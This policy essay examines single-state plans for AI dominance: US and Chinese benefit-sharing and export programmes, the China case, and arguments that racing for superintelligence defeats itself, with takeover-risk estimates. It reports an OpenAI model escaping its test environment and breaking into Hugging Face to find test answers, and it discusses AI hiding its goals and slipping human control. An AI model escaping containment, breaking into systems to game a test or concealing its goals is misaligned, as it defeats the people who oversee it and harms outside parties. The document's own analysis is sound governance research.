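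The same exchange appears in plans without a dominant state. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could offer its safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international research body that would distribute the benefits among its members. A single-state plan makes one government responsible for keeping the promise to share benefits.

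### What there is to share

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats benefit-sharing as an incentive for countries that are not at the forefront of AI. It draws on work published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which Claire Dennis and colleagues add that leading countries may also like the idea if they want a larger share of the world market. They distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, widening access to finished systems, and passing on some of the profits. Countries could also share products made with AI, such as new medicines.

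These benefits differ in how well they protect each side if the other breaks its word:

| What the leader shares | If the leader stops sharing | If the recipient breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The recipient keeps them, though they become outdated within years | It can use them to train dangerous AI |
| Access to models on the leader's servers | The recipient loses access at once | The leader can monitor use and cut it off |
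| Revenue | The recipient loses future payments | It can spend past payments on its own AI |
| Products, such as vaccines or better crops | The recipient keeps the goods and designs it has | They are of little help in building AI |

Giving other countries chips for their own data centres is the most convincing way for the leader to share the benefits of AI, and also the most dangerous. Offering access to a model over the internet is much safer for the leader, but a country that ran its hospitals and tax office on that model would depend on the leader to keep them running. Sharing products developed with AI is perhaps the best compromise, since nobody can take back a vaccine design once it is public. But products do little for a government that wants its own AI industry or expects AI to destroy its export jobs.

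During a race, sharing also takes resources that the leader needs. Every chip that goes abroad is one that the leading project cannot use, and running models for foreign users takes computing power too. After a victory, the leader would probably give up little by sharing, so it can be generous mainly when it no longer needs anyone's agreement.

### Promises from a state that needs nobody

Until it achieves dominance, the United States depends on Taiwan to manufacture its most advanced chips, on the Netherlands for the machines that print them, and on its rivals not to attack. If superintelligence gave it an unbeatable military and a largely automated economy, this dependence would mostly disappear. A country that gave up its own AI in return for later benefits would be trusting the United States to provide them even though it no longer had to.

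Suppose a country's AI programme is worth 30 to it, and the United States promises it benefits worth 50 after a US victory. The country should give up its programme only if it thinks the chance of receiving those benefits is above 60%. If the United States delivers 20 of the 50 immediately, the chance only has to be above one in three, because the country is then risking 10 to gain 30. Early delivery therefore makes the offer much more attractive, and chips would be the most persuasive benefit to deliver early.

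Recent history gives weaker states reasons to doubt the promises of stronger ones. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Libya abandoned its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its government. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. Ukraine and Libya had each given up something that might have protected them.

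Optimists can reply that the promise would be very cheap to keep. If AI raised American output tenfold, from about $30 trillion a year to $300 trillion, giving away a tenth of that would provide roughly $3,800 a year for every person outside the United States and leave Americans nine times as rich as they are now. Even slight goodwill might be enough. But in the past, countries have not always been generous when giving was cheap. The United States spent about a quarter of one percent of its national income on development aid in 2023, and it closed USAID, its main aid agency, in 2025.

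The order that the United States built after 1945 is more encouraging, though it wasn't purely voluntary. Keohane describes how the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and expanded its hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans. Some of the British who accepted the terms saw them as a painful necessity. The arrangement lasted anyway, so reluctant consent can be stable. But throughout the Cold War the United States wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, which gave it a reason to treat them well that a state with no serious rivals would lack.

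A leader could make its promise to share the benefits more credible by giving up some freedom in advance. It could put shares in AI companies into a trust outside its control, keep essential chip factories in partner countries, or let allies hold working copies of the most advanced system. Working copies would probably reassure allies most, because allies could use them to defend their interests if the leader changed its mind, but they would also end the leader's monopoly. The more credible a state makes its promise, the closer its plan comes to the kind of coalition that Amodei proposed, and the less the plan depends on one state.

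### The American export programme

The United States already shares access to its AI on a large scale, but it does so by selling it. A July 2025 executive order created what is now the American SI Exports Program to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, argues that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards."

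Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full stack" with five layers: chips and other infrastructure, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and companies controlled by China or another "country of concern" cannot join the groups. In return, American officials promote the packages abroad and may speed up export licences and help arrange financing.

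Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported that the program's early rollout had delays and some confusion, but that companies were interested. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by July. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November, and that applications for a second phase, for single deals, opened on 30 November.

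The programme's terms cover who may sell and how secure the products must be, but they do not require buyers to give up building their own advanced AI. In exceptional cases, a package may even include AI models from a "National Champion" company in the buyer's own country, which is nearly the opposite of nonproliferation.

In a separate deal with Qatar, the United States set conditions on physical security, remote access and checks on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. American companies will run up to 200,000 of them in data centres in Qatar, and up to 100,000 will go to QAI, the national AI company. The announcement mentions no limit on what QAI may build. For comparison, the AI company xAI opened one of the world's largest training clusters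 in 2024 with about 100,000 chips, which were less powerful than today's.

The main restraint Washington wants from its customers is keeping American computing power away from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November, requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced and would have capped chip sales to most countries.

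Exports could still give the United States leverage for a later bargain, because customers will want newer chips, software updates and access to better models. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If the government ever wants restraint in return, it would do better to ask early, since Qatar, for example, has more reason to accept conditions while the United States still holds most of its 300,000 chips.

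## The case for China as the dominant state

Almost everyone who writes about single-state plans has the United States in mind, but China could also attempt one. The Chinese government has published no such plan, so the case for one has to rest on what the government says about AI, what China can build, and how China treats people who depend on it.

### What Beijing says it wants

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing's recent statements to foreign audiences are mostly about cooperation. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Foreign Ministry published in July 2025, calls AI an "international public good" and argues that only global solidarity can realise its potential while keeping it safe.

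China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month, and 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to create it. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be based in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States is not a member.

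President Xi Jinping set out China's position the next day in his *Keynote speech* (2026) to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI must always be under human control, and that governments should keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control". He also said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and objected to putting one country's security above that of others. The obvious target is US chip controls, though he didn't name the United States.

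Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union. An action plan released the same day adds better access to computing power and support for open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

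The main domestic policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council laid out in August 2025. Its targets are for adoption of AI agents and new AI devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Foreign specialists attribute further aims to Beijing. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She also thinks free Chinese models give China an opportunity to make other countries dependent on it. Xi did not state these aims in his speech, but they are consistent with it.

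"Human control" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the same forum that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's phrase "loss of control" probably does refer to AI systems running amok, and she knows of no earlier time he applied it specifically to AI. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry, as many Western researchers do, about AI pursuing its own goals.

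### Superintelligence or deployment

A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals isn't following a single-state plan, even if it hopes to lead the world in those uses. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. According to the subtitle, neither country can achieve "true tech dominance".

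Kahl and Mitre earlier counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. China could therefore come second in building AGI and still do very well. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the contest with China isn't a race and that racing wouldn't be worthwhile.

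Official documents mostly support Kahl. In his speech, Xi never mentions AGI or superintelligence. He talks about upgrading traditional industries and about AI moving "from the digital world into the physical world". AI Plus's numerical targets are for adoption.

Other specialists think China is pursuing AGI by a different route. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied Wuhan in a 2025 report. They found a programme to spread AI through industry, commerce and the supervision of social life, on the theory that AI grows more capable by learning from the real world. If they are right, deployment is partly a means of reaching AGI, and a count of factory robots can't show whether China puts AGI ahead of the other benefits of deployment.

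Chinese companies are also much more open about their ambitions than the government is. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to "artificial superintelligence". Their Chinese competitors are building very large models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI designed its next flagship model to have about 3 trillion.

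It is unclear whether Beijing emphasises deployment by choice or because it lacks the chips for anything else. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026) describes a belief in Beijing that better software and wide domestic use will overcome foreign restrictions, which suggests that scarcity is at least part of the reason. If so, the policy could change once chips became plentiful, or if American progress frightened the leadership. For now, the evidence fits a government mainly deploying AI and companies trying to reach the frontier with whatever computing power they can get.

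### The gap in months

The United States, not China, has the lead that a single-state plan needs. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

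More recent measurements put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly half a year behind closed ones. This is a reasonable guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten for earlier models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On general ability, Epoch AI estimates that open models have been only four months behind on average since January 2026.

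Some estimates of China's lag are much lower. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at one kind of web programming, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model upset the common view that China was six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily.

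Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One would expect this difference if developers tune their models to the public tests. Kimi K3 also did much worse outside its strongest subjects. A joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four months behind.

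Percentage estimates of the gap are even less informative. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. The two can't be measuring the same thing, and neither shows how long China would need to catch up.

A gap measured in months can also mislead, because it depends on what the leader does. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models through distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes the practice as spreading. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the abilities China develops itself from those it gets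 from the United States, for example through distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

Distillation can bring a Chinese developer close to the leader, but it does little to help it get ahead. It also depends on access to the leader's models, which the leader can restrict. The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship. To lead, China would have to do much more of the development work itself.

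### Power, factories and chips

China's greatest advantages are its electricity supply and industrial capacity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. It accounts for well over a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, compared with about a sixth for the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in Chinese factories in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 34,000 in American factories.

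China also has many capable AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. This makes China's progress hard to stop by hampering one company. But having so many developers spreads scarce chips thinly, and a government that wanted one decisive project would have to take chips from successful companies to supply it.

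Computing power is China's main weakness. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh as much computing power as another is a little over two years behind it. China's models are only about half a year behind, so its developers must be getting unusually good results from their chips, learning from American work, or renting computing power abroad. They are probably doing all three. Renting abroad is becoming harder, and The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

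State direction can't easily fix this. Yu Xiaohui, who used to lead a government research academy, told China Daily that China has built large amounts of computing capacity but hasn't turned all of it into a system as seamless as the one American developers use. Domestic chips often use different software, so developers spend time adapting their models to each. China is also more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

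The robots also need better AI. They succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's index. China's lead in making robot bodies will matter much more once the software can run them.

### Three routes to a Chinese exit

China could most plausibly become dominant by using its industrial scale to catch up late. The United States might build AGI first but still need power stations, factories and robots to turn it into wealth and weapons. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and warns that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

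This strategy relies on automated industry growing slowly enough for China to keep its manufacturing advantage even if it gets advanced AI later. Suppose China starts with five times America's capacity to build robots, but the United States has AI that can run the factories seven months earlier. If automated capacity doubles every year, America's grows about 1.5-fold in those seven months, and China still has more than three times as much when it starts automating. If capacity doubles every three months, America's grows fivefold and China's advantage is gone.

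Even if the bet succeeded, China would be dominant in a world where the United States already had AGI. To reach an exit, it would still have to persuade or force the Americans to accept limits on a technology they had mastered.

China could instead win followers with open models, which are already popular. China Daily reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the month to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. If most of the world's software ran on Chinese models, Beijing would strongly influence technical standards.

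But giving away model weights conflicts with nonproliferation. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. Once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can recall it. Releasing weights also brings China limited influence, because a country that has them can keep using them after a quarrel with Beijing. China would have to close its most capable models before they became too dangerous, and would then lose much of what attracted its followers. Arcesati mentions media reports that some restrictions may be coming, but she can't tell whether the motive is safety or a fear of losing know-how.

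The route closest to Beijing's official statements is based on sovereignty and development aid. China would help other countries use AI, let them run their own affairs, and build common rules through WAICO and the United Nations. In time, members might agree not to build dangerous systems in return for continued help.

So far the offer is small. Xi's 5,000 training places come to about eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. Few of WAICO's known members could build the most advanced AI, so their restraint would do little to end the danger. China's promise to respect sovereignty is also hard to reconcile with enforcement, because finding a hidden AI project may require sending inspectors into a country that doesn't want them. Beijing usually opposes that kind of interference, so it would have to give up part of its promise or leave the rules unenforced.

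### Would a Chinese order be acceptable?

Much of the world might find China's terms easier to accept than America's. Amodei's coalition would ask its partners to support the promotion of democracy, while China doesn't ask other countries to change how they are governed. That would suit most autocracies and perhaps some democracies that resent American pressure, and having fewer demands to meet would give them fewer reasons to rebel.

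China's government might also be better at stopping its own companies. In 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin on what would have been the largest offering in history. That kind of authority would help if a project needed to pause during an intelligence explosion. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders have begun to take AI safety more seriously as their models approach the frontier, though she leaves open whether they will act on it.

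The same authority can keep bad news from reaching the top. When the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new illness in Wuhan in late 2019, police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. An engineer who saw signs that a prized AI system was deceiving its developers would need more protection than Li had.

The strongest objection is that a Chinese victory could make one-party rule permanent. Aschenbrenner's worry about a dictator with perfectly obedient robots applies to a state that already uses technology to control people. In Xinjiang, the authorities combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation, and detained perhaps a million people in camps. AI could make such surveillance cheap enough to use on everyone. Such a regime might be very stable, but it would not meet Convergence Analysis's requirement that the end state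 leave later choices open.

Hong Kong is a discouraging precedent for any foreign government that hopes China would use such methods only at home. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the territory's way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years after 1997. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law that the authorities used to jail much of the opposition. Britain protested but could not enforce the treaty, and after a Chinese victory every other country would be in a similar position. Taiwan would have even more to fear. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, notes that Taiwan is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

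### Objections that also apply to an American winner

Several of these objections apply to any dominant state. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be equally dangerous whether China or the United States had built it. Either country, if it won, would have to monitor AI projects everywhere and could break its promises once it no longer needed anyone's help. Xi's complaint about a "solo performance" would apply to a Chinese project as much as to an American one.

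Most people would also have no vote in the dominant state, whether it was the United States or China. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and nobody else votes in their elections. China has about 17%, but its citizens can't vote the Communist Party out.

The lock-in argument is stronger against China, because one party there already controls the courts, the army and the press. An American leader who wanted permanent power would first have to overcome institutions that can resist him, and citizens could find out about the attempt and organise against it. But superintelligence in the hands of the executive could quickly weaken those institutions, so this initial advantage lasts only if Congress and the courts keep some control over the project while it is being built.

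The two countries are harder to compare on continuity. American policy can reverse after any election, which makes long-term promises to other countries less reliable. Chinese policy has been steadier, but it depends heavily on Xi Jinping, who removed the presidency's term limits in 2018 and has named no successor. A country that accepted his terms would know very little about who would have to honor them in twenty years.

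## The case that racing for dominance defeats itself

A government that races for dominance assumes that winning would leave it safer than not racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption is wrong even on the racers' own premises. They use those premises to derive three barriers that the leading state would have to get past in turn: war with its rivals, loss of control of its own AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home.

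### War with rivals

Superintelligence would be decisive only if it removed other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons and arrived too suddenly for them to keep up. China and Russia would therefore have a strong reason to attack an American project before it finished. They might use cyberweapons or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited attack.

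Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk that a rival attacks. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Tight security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't steal the work may have no way to keep up except to attack. If they can steal it, the lead disappears.

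Rivals would have a motive for war, but it doesn't follow that they would probably start one. A government that cares most about survival would also fear American retaliation, and before attacking it would need to believe that the project was close to success and that an attack would delay it for a long time. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader, but the players, unlike real governments, were not risking their own cities.

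They also dismiss the case of unaware rivals too quickly. The United States might want superintelligence even if nobody else was racing, to stop anyone from building a dangerous version later. It might also expect China to start racing in a few years and hope to finish first. This scenario is plausible because Beijing's official plans are mostly about deployment. But a publicly announced American crash programme would probably make China interested in superintelligence too.

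### Loss of control

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, says that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it would be much more dangerous to the country that owns it. He thinks that, under current conditions, advanced AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions imply a greater risk of losing control of the AI, though they don't estimate that risk. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's, so an advocate of racing can't consistently promise overwhelming power and treat the AI's escape as a manageable accident. That part of the argument should convince anyone who accepts that AI could become so powerful.

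The claim that racing makes an escape more likely is less certain. The argument is that one state can gain a decisive lead before others catch up only if AI improves very quickly, which leaves little time to adapt safety methods to each new generation. But nobody knows how much time adapting them would take, and a lead could also grow slowly, through investment and better chips. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see a slow lead coming and intervene, and that the technology would spread before the lead became decisive.

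Developers' record in 2026 supports the worry. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. The model was far weaker than a superintelligence and was apparently trying to score well, not to seize power, yet OpenAI failed to contain it.

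A national project could prevent many such escapes by cutting its data centres off from the internet. But isolation would help much less once the government used the AI to design weapons or run military operations, which is how it would get its decisive advantage. OpenAI also discovered this failure, so it could learn from it. Kokotajlo worries more about an AI that understands its situation well enough to hide its goals until it no longer needs to.

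### Power at home and the total risk

The last barrier Katzke and Futerman describe is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones. The American military could already overpower any domestic opponent, but a president who wanted to use it for a coup would need thousands of people to obey. Obedient AI could remove that need, and with it a safeguard against coups. Anyone who favors racing to protect democracy therefore has to weigh the risk that the project itself would end democracy.

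Racing can still be rational. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence. But if war and the end of democracy each have a 10% chance too, and the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27% (1 − 0.9³), which is higher than the 20% risk of holding back. If China is 80% likely to go ahead, racing looks better again.

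So the case against racing depends heavily on whether an agreement could make a Chinese project unlikely. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios against the four main dangers. In their preferred scenario, governments first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. They then halt the most advanced development until researchers know how to continue safely, which could take decades.

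| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that Barnett and Scher say follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. This favours the halt, because its description includes the world's agreement to it. They list the difficulty of getting that agreement as a drawback, but don't factor it into the risk ratings. A halt that several countries secretly ignored would deserve much worse ratings.

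The national project also looks less extreme compared with light regulation, which is closer to current policy. Barnett and Scher expect a high risk of losing control under both. The project would reduce misuse but increase the danger from war and lock-in.

MIRI's *Summary* argues that even a country that won the race would not keep its dominance, because the AI would "immediately or eventually end up with the power." This follows if MIRI is right to expect that nobody will be able to make superintelligence share its builders' goals in time. The argument is much weaker for a reader who gives the winning country a 90% chance of keeping control of its AI, though the dangers of war and lock-in would remain.

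The halt would leave many uses of AI legal, including narrow systems for biology and medicine. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and ban dangerous research. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that better ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

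### The AI Futures Project's plans

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh describes four plans that the group uses. Most of its staff tentatively agree with his views. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. In Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that won't cooperate, and uses the lead for safety research, much as Aschenbrenner proposes. Plan C relies on a leading company to slow down for safety, and in Plan D companies race each other with little restraint.

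Marsh thinks Plan A is much better than Plan B, mainly because Plan B has no good ending. The United States could impose its will on China with a superweapon, or try to get such a weapon sooner by handing control to AI systems that might not share human goals. China might escalate towards war to prevent either. The two countries could still make a deal, but years of hostile chip production would make the deal harder to verify.

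He writes that existential risks from a takeover by AI or people are "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. Taken literally, this means Plan A carries at least half of Plan B's risk, which would be true even if both plans were equally dangerous. From the context, he almost certainly means "at most half as likely."

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause new training while inspectors locate the world's chips, and then resume research in the open. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and don't allow superintelligence until 2040. To discourage cheating, each country builds new data centres where the other could easily destroy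 them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada.

Hamamoto also reports the following estimates. The odds of each plan happening are ranges of estimates from five of the authors, and the other figures come from co-author Eli Lifland.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
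| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

On these figures, the chance of an AI takeover is 28% under Plan A and 50% under Plan B, so Plan A cuts it by a little less than half. Marsh's comparison also covers people who use AI to seize power, so it need not match this one. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and his co-authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt).

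Even these critics prefer a careful government project to an unrestrained race between companies. But they fear a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, adding an early risk of war to all the dangers of Plan D.

Plan A may also start too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would come roughly two years after the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent.

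### The critique of "AGI realism"

Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" is the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that its builders must not botch the job. Critics reply that treating AI this way helps create the threat. When American officials say that AI will determine who dominates the world, Chinese officials have reason to build it faster and guard it more closely, which the Americans then take as proof that they were right. Katzke and Futerman similarly think Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

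Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how these ideas spread in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Officials came to expect AGI soon and to see it as decisive, much as Aschenbrenner does. Together with the existing rivalry, these beliefs led to a strategy of doing everything possible to keep China from reaching AGI first.

Beliefs about how much the first builder of AGI would gain can affect how much danger people accept. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Their views on this gain shaped how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis less stable.

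The critique explains American policy better than Chinese policy. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI, and in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Talk of superintelligence therefore wasn't necessary to start the rivalry. And if superintelligence would be decisive, China's government could work that out on its own. American rhetoric can still lead China to that conclusion sooner and make it harder to win support in both countries for a later agreement.

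### The race is already on

Supporters of a national project can reply that American restraint would only help whoever kept going. The critics partly agree, since all five AI Futures authors who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely path. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. This approach would probably work for a while, but the American lead would shrink if China learned to advance on its own.

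Marsh considers whether racing might also improve the terms of a deal, since a China that expects to lose has more reason to negotiate. But a stronger position could make the United States less interested in an agreement and China more afraid of being attacked. He finds it unclear whether policies that strengthen the American position, such as export controls, help or hurt overall.

### Enforcing a halt or a lead

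The single-state plan also ends with a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, so it only postpones the enforcement problem that a halt faces now. A lead may look easier to maintain than a halt because the United States can build its own AI without anyone's permission, while a halt requires every capable country to stop. By the time the United States had to enforce the ban, it might have superintelligence to help, but it would face more chips, more people who knew how to use them, and rivals with new reasons to resist.

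Inspections work best when a weapons project looks different from civilian work and is not mixed into the rest of the economy. Otherwise inspectors either see too little to catch cheating or so much that they learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to distinguish because of its enormous data centres. 80,000 Hours reports an AI Futures estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

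Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, however. The leading companies use around half their computing power for research and development, according to estimates Kokotajlo cited to the Senate, and much of the rest serves customers. *AI 2040* therefore calls for devices that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

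Lasting agreement may be even harder. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for decades but that the last one expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to an indefinite halt mainly because it thinks a halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then restart with less safety research behind it. MIRI accepts a longer halt because it expects alignment to be very difficult. The AI Futures Project concedes that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A."

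### From national project to halt

A government that starts racing could still change its mind. Barnett and Scher want any national project to be ready to drop its attempt to build superintelligence and help enforce a global halt instead. Some of its earlier work would still be useful, since it would already have brought the leading American developers together, secured their research and learned to track foreign projects. It might also know better than anyone why the technology was dangerous.

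The project would first have to recognise the danger. Barnett and Scher suggest looking at easier problems of the same kind. If developers still can't stop users from tricking their models into breaking the rules, for example, they will probably fail to give a superintelligence more complicated safety properties. The project would also need people with the authority to stop it, and its leaders might have to give up the power they had gained.

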